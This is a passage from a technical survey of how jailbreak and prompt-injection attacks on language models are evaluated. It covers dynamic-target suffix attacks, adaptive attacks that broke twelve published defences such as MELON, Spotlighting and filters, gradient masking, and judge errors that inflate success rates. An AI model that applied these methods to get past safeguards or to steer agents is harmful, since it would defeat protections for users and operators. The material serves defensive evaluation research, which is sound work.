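which is 26% for thirty samples and 63% for a hundred. Xiu and colleagues give the general form of this formula, with the probability of any unsafe answer in place of the 1%.

Success in one round makes the next easier. If a few gradient steps raise the answer's probability from 1% to 5%, another thirty samples have a 79% chance of including it. A fixed-target attack lacks this feedback because it uses no other answers while it optimises.

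### Where the bound is weak

The inequality holds for complete answers but not for openings. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the probability of an opening is the sum over all its continuations, including the harmless ones. For an opening $a$, the valid bound is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) \ge P(a \mid x)\,P(\text{harmful} \mid a, x).$$

An attack that raises only the first factor can leave the product small, as often happens with the affirmative target. Xiu and colleagues also optimise only an opening, so their method has the same limitation. But they take the opening from the sampled answer that a judge scored as most harmful. If that answer was harmful, the model has completed that opening harmfully at least once.

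A longer target would narrow the gap, but it is also less probable, so its bound is looser. Target length made little difference in tests on Llama 3 8B with 100 AdvBench requests. The success rate was 87% with 5 tokens, 94% with 20 and 89% with 256, with no clear trend at the lengths in between.

Even the better bounds are far too loose to explain a successful attack. A log-probability of −28.03 corresponds to a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-13}$, so the sampled text in the earlier example guarantees almost nothing about the total probability. But if that text had 20 tokens, their typical probability would be about 25% each. A model that assigns those tokens such high probabilities could easily write something similar in other words. Raising the probability of one answer presumably raises that of many related answers too, but this doesn't follow from the inequality.

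The sampled targets support this reading. Xiu and colleagues print many targets sampled at temperatures of 3 and above that are barely grammatical, yet the resulting suffixes often led to fluent harmful answers at the ordinary temperature. The attack evidently doesn't need the model to reproduce the target.

### How much the sampling matters

A higher temperature should make rare answers easier to find. Suppose the first token decides whether the model refuses, and that the model complies 1% of the time at a temperature of 1. The temperature formula then gives these chances:

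| Temperature | Compliance in one answer | Compliance in at least one of 30 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 4% |
| 1 | 1% | 26% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 94% |

If the attack worked mainly by finding rare harmful answers, it should do much worse with fewer sampled answers or a lower temperature. Xiu and colleagues varied both settings on Llama 3 8B, again with 100 requests. The success rate was 94% with 30 sampled answers per round and still 90% with only one, when the judge had nothing to choose from. Lowering the sampling temperature from 2 to 0.1, which makes the samples almost identical, reduced the success rate only to 88%.

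With one sample in each of 20 rounds, an answer whose probability stayed at 1% would turn up in only 18% of runs. The 1% example therefore shows how resampling can help, but most of the successes must have come about in some other way. Perhaps harmful answers to these requests were not so rare, or targets only slightly less guarded than a refusal were enough for the search to make progress. The attack also checks an ordinary answer after every gradient step, which gives it up to 200 chances to succeed. The tests of these settings can't distinguish between these explanations.

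### Alternating between targets and prompts

The bound from a single target is a special case of a variational bound, a standard tool in statistics. Let $q$ be any set of weights on the harmful answers that add up to 1. Jensen's inequality, which follows from the curved shape of the logarithm, gives

$$\log P(\text{harmful} \mid x) \ge \sum_{y\,\text{harmful}} q(y)\,\log\frac{P(y \mid x)}{q(y)}.$$

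If all the weight is on one answer $r$, the bound is $\log P(r \mid x)$ again. Spreading the weight over several answers can tighten it. Suppose a model has only three harmful answers, with probabilities of 4%, 3% and 1%, for a total of 8%.

| Weights | Lower bound on the total |
|---|---|
| All on the 1% answer | 1% |
| All on the 4% answer | 4% |
| Equal weights | 6.9% |
| In proportion to probability | 8% |

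The bound equals the total when the weights are proportional to probability. Alternating maximization uses this fact by repeating two steps. The first holds the prompt fixed and chooses the best weights, which makes the bound equal the total. The second holds the weights fixed and searches for a prompt that raises the bound. Because the second step only raises the bound, the total can't fall. The expectation-maximization algorithm, which statisticians use to fit models with hidden variables, works the same way.

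Sampling new answers corresponds to the first step, and adjusting the suffix corresponds to the second. A fixed-target attack performs only the second step and keeps all the weight on one text throughout.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, prove a closely related result. They start from the expected harm score $J(x)$ that the REINFORCE attack maximises. With $R(y)$ again standing for the judge's score of an answer, they define a distribution that favours answers which are both probable and harmful,

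$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\,R(y)}{J(x)}.$$

Dividing the REINFORCE gradient by $J(x)$ then gives

$$\nabla \log J(x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log P(y \mid x).$$

Raising the expected harm at the current prompt therefore amounts to raising the log-probability of targets drawn from $\pi$. If the judge outputs only yes or no, $\pi$ equals the best weights in the variational bound.

An ideal version of the dynamic-target method would therefore sample answers at the ordinary temperature, pick one at random from those that the judge marks as harmful, and take one gradient step towards the complete answer. The selected answer is an exact draw from $\pi$, so on average the step goes in the direction that raises $\log P(\text{harmful} \mid x)$ fastest. If none of the samples is harmful, this ideal version has no target and must sample again.

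The real attack differs from the ideal in that it samples at a higher temperature, always takes the highest-scoring answer, and keeps only that answer's opening. It also takes ten steps before it resamples, although $\pi$ changes after the first step. Xiu and colleagues found that resampling more often helped, as this last difference would suggest.

When the attack uses only one target at a time, it also no longer guarantees that the total probability of harmful answers won't fall. Suppose a model has two harmful answers, one with a probability of 20% and the other with 1%, and the attack targets the rarer one because the judge scores it slightly higher. Ten steps might raise that answer's probability to 5% while the other's drops to 2%. The target's bound would then have improved from 1% to 5%, but the total would have fallen from 21% to 7%. The feasibility term in the 2026 version should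 make such choices less likely, because it gives some weight to what the model can readily produce.

### Several targets, or none

Xu and colleagues built their attack, OPUR, for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools. OPUR uses several targets at once. The attacker wants a particular tool call or product choice, so that part of each target stays fixed. At each update, OPUR generates up to three complete answers and inserts the name of that tool or product where the model already gives it a fairly high probability. It then averages the gradient over the most promising versions. The text around the name therefore changes with the model's behaviour.

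On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, OPUR succeeded on 57% of cases against Llama 3.1 8B with one answer per update, 63% with two and 75% with three. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, its success rate rose from 5% to 27%, though with only 60 cases. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected instructions, it rose from 46% to 49%, which is too small a change to mean much with 100 cases. These results are broadly what we would expect if several targets approximate $\pi$ better than one, but each extra answer adds computation to every update.

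An attack can also work without a target text. *NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) uses gradients to maximise the probability that the model's output is unsafe, without requiring any particular wording. It reports an average success rate of 96.8% on AdvBench after 100 iterations. Resampling is therefore only one way to avoid the limits of a fixed text, and a high success rate for a dynamic target doesn't show that changing the text is necessary.

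### Is a moving target a homotopy?

Like continuation, the dynamic-target method moves by small steps and starts each round from the suffix the previous round produced. If the targets shift from refusals through partial answers to full compliance, the early rounds also look like easier versions of the final problem.

In a homotopy, someone specifies the whole family of problems beforehand, including the last one. When targets are drawn from the model's own answers, each new objective depends on those answers, so two runs on the same request can follow different routes. The attacker fixes a standard for success but no final text. ADC is an intermediate case. Its schedule also responds to the progress of the search, but its final problem is always to find real tokens that produce the affirmative target.

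The classical theorems therefore have little bearing on this method. The implicit function theorem describes how a solution changes as a parameter $t$ varies smoothly, but replacing one target text with another is a jump. The convergence proof of Hazan and colleagues requires a bound on how far the minimum moves between stages, and nobody can state such a bound for targets the model has not yet written.

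The method is better described as alternating maximization. On this description, the objective is always to raise the total probability of harmful answers, and each new target approximates that objective. The main advantage over a fixed-target search is the better objective, but the search can still get stuck at a local maximum, like any other local search.

The mathematics also covers only harmful targets, because a refusal, however hesitant, gives no lower bound on the probability of harm. Making a hesitant refusal more likely helps only if the model's answers then happen to become more harmful, as they did in the traced run. Xiu and colleagues warn that continuing to optimise towards a safe target may stall the attack, and they rely on the next sample to provide a better target. The lower bound explains why a probable harmful answer makes a better target than an improbable one, but the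 idea that a series of half-refusals leads towards such an answer is an analogy with continuation, supported by experiments.

### Forty open models

Xiu and colleagues ran the largest test of the method, on 40 open models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. They used 100 AdvBench requests, set no limit on the number of rounds, and counted a request as broken once an answer in any round met the standard for success. The attack succeeded on every request with every model, after 13.68 rounds on average. Xiu and colleagues conclude that static methods, which keep their targets fixed, substantially underestimate how vulnerable models are.

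Part of the 100% success rate comes from the stopping rule. If an attack has a constant chance $p$ of success in each round, its chance of succeeding within $m$ rounds is $1 - (1-p)^m$, which approaches 100% for any $p$ above zero. The number of rounds is therefore more informative than the final success rate. With a constant chance per round, an average of 13.68 rounds would mean a chance of about 7%. Half the requests would then take ten rounds or more, and only about one in 2,000 would take more than a hundred. The actual distribution was much more uneven, with the median request needing only a few rounds and some needing hundreds.

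The original version, which was limited to 20 rounds, was tested on five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. It succeeded on 59% to 99% of AdvBench requests and 75% to 88% of HarmBench requests, depending on the model. The models and details of the method were different in the later test, so we can't attribute the whole difference in success rates to the limit.

Some of the suffixes also worked on models that the attacker couldn't inspect. Xiu and colleagues built suffixes using only Llama 3 8B and tested them on two much larger models. The suffixes succeeded on 85% of requests to Llama 3 70B and 70% of those to Kimi K2. An attacker therefore doesn't always need to sample from the model under attack, though having a related one helps.

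If the judge was right about the successes, the worst-case rate $W$ on these 100 requests is 100% for all 40 models, at least in the sense that some prompt led to one harmful answer. Any fixed-target test with a lower figure for the same requests then understates $W$, whatever the reason for its failures. The result is weaker evidence about the best-attacker rate $B(c)$, because an attack with unlimited rounds has no fixed budget $c$. It also doesn't show by itself that the moving target made the difference, because the attacks differ in search budget as well as in choice of target. A standard GCG run stops after 500 steps, while this attack may continue for hundreds of rounds.

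## Adaptive attacks on published defences

Many defences have passed their authors' tests and then failed against later attacks, most of which were adaptive, meaning tuned to the defence in question. Nasr and colleagues cite years of such cases as a reason to distrust tests that rely on ready-made attacks. But an attacker can adapt an attack to a defence without changing the attack's target during the search, and vice versa.

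### Adapting to a defence without moving the target

The attack that Xiu and colleagues ran on forty models changed its target every round, but nobody tailored it to a particular defence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tailored their attacks to specific defences. One defence adds a second network to a classifier of handwritten digits to detect manipulated images. This detector caught 98% of the images from an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then merged the two networks into a single classifier with eleven classes, ten for the digits and one for "detected", and ran the same attack on it. The attack still aimed at one wrong digit, chosen beforehand, but the image now also had to stay out of the "detected" class. The attack succeeded every time, and the changes to the image were only about 10% larger than those needed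 without the detector.

An adaptive attack can change both the target and other parts of the method. Geisler and colleagues drew their targets from the model's answers, and against circuit breakers they also changed the starting text to suit the defence. An adaptive attack's success is evidence that fixed targets understate vulnerability only if changing the target caused that success.

### The record on image classifiers

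The practice of re-examining defences comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten detection methods from the first seven papers on the subject. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen more in 2020. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, tested 49 models with a single standard suite of attacks.

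| Study | Sample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 detectors | All evaded. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 defences | Six broken completely and one partly. Two performed as reported |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 defences | All substantially weaker than reported |
| Croce and Hein | 49 models | 48 weaker than reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points |

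By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive test, whereas almost none had in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still broke the thirteen they examined. They found that authors often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out how to change it for the new one, so a test described as adaptive could still be weak.

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to test defences without depending on the tester's skill. The suite combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. It measures accuracy under attack, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. The median drop from the published figure was about 4 percentage points, but eight models dropped by more than 30. Much of the suite's strength comes from using different kinds of attack. On one model, a gradient attack with the standard loss left accuracy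 at 89%, while another attack in the suite reduced it to zero.

Some of the attacks in AutoAttack benefit from using fixed targets. Croce and Hein compared an attack that accepts any wrong label with a version that aims at nine particular wrong labels in turn. On photographs, the targeted version reduced accuracy further in 35 of 36 comparisons. Fixing the target for each search has little downside when a classifier has ten labels, because an attacker can try every wrong one, but a language model has far too many possible harmful answers to try them all.

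A standard suite can still miss weaknesses that a tailored attack finds. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that combines known components into an attack tailored to each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, it found 3% to 51% more adversarial examples than the standard suite AutoAttack, and on the other 14 it did about as well or slightly better.

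### Gradient masking

Seven of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined caused gradient masking, which means that an attacker can no longer get useful gradients from the model. The attacker's search for adversarial examples then fails, even though they still exist.

Rounding the loss can stop a gradient attack without moving the minimum. Suppose an attacker starts at $x = 0$ and wants to minimise the loss $(x-1)^2$, which the defender rounds to two decimal places. At $x = 0$ the loss is 1. At $x = 0.001$ it is 0.998, which rounds to 1.00, so the slope appears to be zero and a gradient attack stops at once. But at $x = 0.1$ the loss is 0.81. An attacker who compares the losses at $x = 0$ and $x = 0.1$ gets a slope of −1.9, close to the true value of −2, and can go on to the minimum at $x = 1$.

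One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, works in a similar way. It replaces each brightness value in an image with a row of zeros and ones, much as the liquid in a thermometer passes a series of marks. A small change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so ordinary gradients are useless to an attacker. The inventors' own attack, built for this kind of input, left the classifier's accuracy at 50%. Athalye and colleagues ran the classifier normally but computed the gradients as if each step were a smooth ramp. Accuracy fell to 0% under the same limit on changes to the image.

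The inventors also combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone gives about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier less robust, which the inventors' weaker test had not detected.

Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to mask gradients. It keeps only the largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the loss jump. The original paper reported 50% accuracy under attack for the best version. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. This is the Gaussian smoothing used in continuation methods, except that they kept its width constant instead of reducing it.

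Gradient masking is an example of the missing path, one of the four faults a test can have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that masking can stop an optimiser from finding adversarial inputs without reducing their number.

Athalye and colleagues list symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
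- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A single large step does better than many small ones.
- Allowing larger changes to the input does not raise the success rate, or unlimited changes do not bring it to 100%.

The first symptom can also appear in language models. For example, PAIR far outperformed GCG on Qwen3-4B, although GCG's very short run would explain that gap equally well.

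### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues re-examined language-model defences in this way in October 2025, in a study later published at the USENIX Security conference. They argue that the evaluation of these defences had become worse than that of image classifiers a decade earlier, because most authors tested against old jailbreak prompts or ran a standard attack with a small budget. The twelve defences they chose fall into four groups.

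Three of the defences rely on prompts. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective instruction optimised against known attacks. Circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model itself. Four other defences are filters, separate programs that look for attacks in what the model reads or writes.

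The last two defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and treats the input as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, they probably came from an injected instruction.

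The attacks came from four kinds of search:

- Gradient search, in the form of ordinary GCG, which Nasr and colleagues used only against RPO. They consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model proposes a prompt, sees the response and a score, and tries again, up to five times per session. Training then makes its more successful proposals more likely. The attacking model also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
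- Evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts and a second model rates the results from 1 to 10. Nasr and colleagues added the ratings because a plain verdict of success or failure would have given the search no way to recognise progress.
- People, in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The next table gives the new results for the automated attacks.

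| Defence | Type | Search | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Evolutionary | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | Evolutionary | Above 95% |
| RPO | Prompt | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit breakers | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Evolutionary | 96% |
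| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Evolutionary | About 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Filter | Evolutionary | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Secret | Evolutionary | 95% |

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. They warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because the benchmarks differ.

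### How much came from adapting

Nasr and colleagues also report a comparison for the prompt-injection defences that separates the effect of searching from the effect of the defence. They took 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as e-mail and travel bookings while an attacker plants instructions in the data. They ran both a fixed, ready-made injection and the evolutionary search, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

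| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ready-made | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, ready-made | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
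| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

In the first row, the search raised the success rate by 70 points on one model and 75 on the other, even though there was no defence to adapt to. So most of the gap between the old and new figures for these defences comes from replacing a fixed prompt with a search that responds to feedback, rather than from knowledge of a particular defence.

In tests of MELON on a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, the ready-made injection succeeded in 23% of scenarios, the search without knowledge of the defence in 76%, and the search with full knowledge in 95%. As a rough division, searching accounts for 53 points of the increase and knowledge of the defence for 19.

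The table also shows that Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and that PIGuard lowered it on both models. However, PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget, such as several searches in parallel, would also bring the success rate on GPT-5 Mini close to 100%.

### Human attackers

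People and the evolutionary search attacked the same 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each combination and the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

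A defence that somebody eventually breaks may still make attacks much harder. In the competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning when it had no defence, and 0.4% succeeded when MELON protected it. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with the Spotlighting defence (44%) than without it (29%). The participants didn't know which defences they faced, and their skill and persistence varied, so these rates are only a rough guide to the effort an attack takes.

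### Later tests and defences that held

Later tests also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than ready-made ones, though the gaps are often smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests several defences against both kinds of attack and compares the most successful attack of each kind. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for ready-made attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the strongest defences against ready-made attacks, but adaptive attacks against them succeeded up to 50% of the time. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) attacks a jailbreak detector that had reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings, and succeeds on up to 53% of requests. The paper's replacement for the detector held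 an adaptive attack to 7%.

The defences that have held up best do not rely on the model to recognise an attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine ways of protecting secrets. Every one that depended on the model eventually leaked. Only a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

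*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's tool calls against a list of permitted actions. On a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, a ready-made injection succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written to get around Progent succeeded in only 2.6%.

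An attacker who knows the defence can always use the ready-made injection, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that they disguised their injection so well that the agent was less inclined to obey it. They tried only one template, written by hand, and say that the low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Progent also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

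### What the sample can support

Almost every re-examination has found less robustness than was first reported. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, and all twelve failed. If those twelve were a random sample, we could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 78% of all such defences would fail, since $0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$. But researchers have reasons to pick defences that look breakable, and a re-examination that confirms the original result is harder to publish. If breakable defences were three times as likely to enter the sample, the lower bound would fall to 54%.

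This objection applies to some samples more than others. Athalye and colleagues included every defence at the conference they studied that met stated criteria, except two with mathematical proofs and one that addressed only black-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and they report all their initial choices, whatever the outcome. Croce and Hein sought the broadest sample, but some authors did not supply their models or code.

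Nasr and colleagues wanted to cover a range of techniques, but their AgentDojo tests left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads untrusted data. They skipped these because the attack was "guaranteed to fail" in most of the chosen scenarios, and they add that such defences suit only some tasks. Their result therefore applies to defences that leave the model open to manipulation, and provides little evidence about those that limit what a manipulated model can do.

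Adversarial training and proven guarantees have also held up for image classifiers, within limits. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but it scales poorly and does not carry over to other kinds of manipulation. Proven guarantees typically cover only some of the changes that are too small for a person to notice.

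In Croce and Hein's survey, the widest sample, the original tests nearly always overstated robustness, usually by a few points and sometimes by more than 30. The error is therefore systematic in direction, but it is typically much smaller than in the famous cases. No comparable survey exists for language models, so nobody knows whether gaps of 70 points or more are typical of their defences or only of the ones researchers chose to re-examine.

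Attackers also differ in capability, not only in their knowledge of the defence. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compares attacking models of increasing general ability, up to Gemini 4 Argon, and finds that defenders resisted fewer attacks as the attacker became more capable. On the 80 scenarios of Nasr and colleagues, a ready-made attack program broke two, and an adaptive attack broke six with 25 queries each. A defence that passed a fair test in 2024 may therefore fail in 2026 because the attacker has a better model. For this reason, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which re-tests published defences with a search adapted to each, describes its results as coming from a harder test and "not a correction of the original papers".

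The attacks seldom changed their target. In the AgentDojo tests, every query in the evolutionary search tried to make the agent carry out the same specified action. The reinforcement-learning attack on StruQ aimed for a fixed phrase. For RPO and circuit breakers, the score combined the probability of a fixed text with a judge's rating of the answer. A better objective may therefore have contributed to those results, but Nasr and colleagues did not test the two parts separately. The ready-made injection understated the vulnerability of an undefended GPT-5 Mini by at least 75 points, and the search that revealed this gap had the same fixed goal as the injection.

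## Judge errors and inflated success rates

The inequality $T \le B(c) \le W$ assumes the judge makes no mistakes. If it does make mistakes, a test result can exceed the best-attacker rate and even the worst-case rate. For example, if no allowed input can break a model but the judge labels some of its refusals as successful attacks, the measured success rate is above zero. The gaps between weak and strong attacks are therefore lower bounds on the understatement only if the strong attacks' successes were real.

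### False successes and missed harm

Early jailbreak studies often counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that, when asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, warned parents about the danger instead. The phrase check counted this warning as a success. A check of only the first few words also counts an answer as a success if it opens with "Sure, here is" and then refuses or, as Gemma 1.1 did, continues harmlessly.

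The phrase check also counts off-topic and garbled answers as successes. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into four languages with little training data, such as Zulu. This attack had a 96% success rate by the phrase check, but 2.7% when judged by a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were. Of 50 final answers from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English. In another test, they sampled 100 answers from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 unmodified requests. The success rate was 100% by the phrase check and 50% by the stricter judge. An informal review by hand put it at about 42%, so repeated sampling had found real failures as well as false positives.

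Souly, Lu and colleagues had documented the problem two years earlier in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). They tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests in Scots Gaelic, but got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They then had people rate 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared automated judges' scores with the median rating.

| Judge | Average bias | Average size of error |
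|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 with a harm scale | +0.21 | 0.26 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.08 |

StrongREJECT scores a refusal as zero and any other answer by how specific and convincing it is. Most of the older judges overestimated harm, but the moderation filter missed much of it.

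Newer judges can also miss harm. Davis and colleagues asked three small language models whether answers complied with the request. The models missed 30%, 74% and 82% of the answers that people had labelled as substantive compliance.

### How errors shift a measured rate

Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. With one answer per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

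$$\text{measured rate} = \mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two models each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones from the first model, but 76% and 16% from the second.

*ATTCK-R* (2026) estimates from 300 human-labelled conversations that its judge has a false-positive rate of about 12% and misses about 15% of violations. The formula then gives:

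| True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 25% | 30% |
| 44% | 44% |
| 75% | 67% |
| 95% | 81% |

The same judge overstates the vulnerability of robust models and understates that of weak ones. *ATTCK-R* puts the resulting error at about 2.5 percentage points, but by this formula the error is that small only if the true success rate is between about 35% and 54%.

Repeated attempts make judge errors more likely to overstate success rates. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 50 answers is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39.5%, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate. In 200 answers it is 87%. Missed harmful answers matter less as attempts accumulate, because a real success goes uncounted only if the judge misses every harmful answer to a request. With five harmful answers and a 15% chance of missing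 each, that happens less than once in ten thousand cases.

### A human audit of flagged answers

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers audited 6,642 model answers. The research team ran five attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. The attacks were GCG, its REINFORCE version, PAIR, sampling answers to the plain request, and Best-of-N. Best-of-N randomly changes characters in a request, up to 10,000 times in this study, and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful.

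StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge screened the answers, and people labelled only those it had flagged. They rated each answer from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted 3 or more as harmful. The labels measure compliance, not accuracy, so malicious code that would not run still counted. The team labelled 2,370 answers itself and hired labellers for the rest. When it rechecked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, it agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

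Only 1,437 of the flagged answers, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round, but it also says that answers became scarcer as the ratings rose, which fits the counts.)

The team then tested four other judges on a sample of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did little better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier, which had scored the results of Geisler and colleagues, correctly classified 45% of the answers to plain requests from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the judges' thresholds would not have solved the problem. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge had a 64% chance of scoring a random harmful answer above a random harmless one for GCG and a 48% chance for its REINFORCE version, compared with 50% for guessing.

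*A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes this to three differences between the answers used to validate judges and those they score in attack tests. Attacks distort the text, models have different styles, and some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others. Adding judges helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes, and on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

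Judges did much better in other tests. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best judge agreed with the human labels on 92% of one set and 95% of the other. StrongREJECT, run with a different language model, agreed on about 90% and 93%.

The way the audit chose its answers explains part of the difference. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones, and an attack produces 10,000 answers, of which 200 are harmful. The judge flags 180 harmful answers and 490 harmless ones. It classifies about 95% of all answers correctly, yet only 27% of those it flags are harmful. On a sample of flagged answers balanced between harmful and harmless, this judge scores exactly 50%, and so does any other judge that always agrees with it. The audit therefore shows that a flagged answer from a long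 search is weak evidence of harm, which matters because those answers determine the success rate, but it doesn't show that judges are useless on ordinary mixtures of answers.

Mu's results also show how a judge's errors can offset each other. In one set of 330 answers, none of them refusals, people labelled 73 as successes. The published rates for JailbreakBench's judge imply that it flagged 85 answers as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Its total was only 12 too high, although 48 of its verdicts were wrong.

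### Best-of-N and the price of sampling

The audit suggests that some reported gains from repeated sampling come from judge errors. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before correction and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplies each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful.

This rough correction suits requests with only one flagged answer. When a request has several, the attack succeeds if any one of them is harmful. If each flagged answer has a 22% chance of being harmful and the judge's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of five is harmful is $1 - 0.78^5$, or 71%. If errors cluster on particular requests, the true figure is lower. The correction also leaves out harmful answers that the judge missed, since nobody labelled the answers it did not flag. The new ranking is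 therefore less certain than the finding that many successes were false. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

### Searching against the judge

An attack that uses the judge's score during the search selects for the judge's mistakes. Suppose a search tries 1,000 prompts, and ten produce harmful answers. The judge recognises nine of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The search then has about 29 flagged prompts, of which about 20 produced harmless answers. If it builds on the highest-scoring prompts, it may use its remaining steps to make harmless answers look more harmful to this judge.

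Best-of-N exploits judge errors only by selecting among answers, while the REINFORCE attack also uses the judge's scores to steer its next steps. JailJudge performed worse on the REINFORCE answers, which is consistent with this steering leading to more judge errors. However, the comparison covers only one judge and one model, and a different judge had guided the attack.

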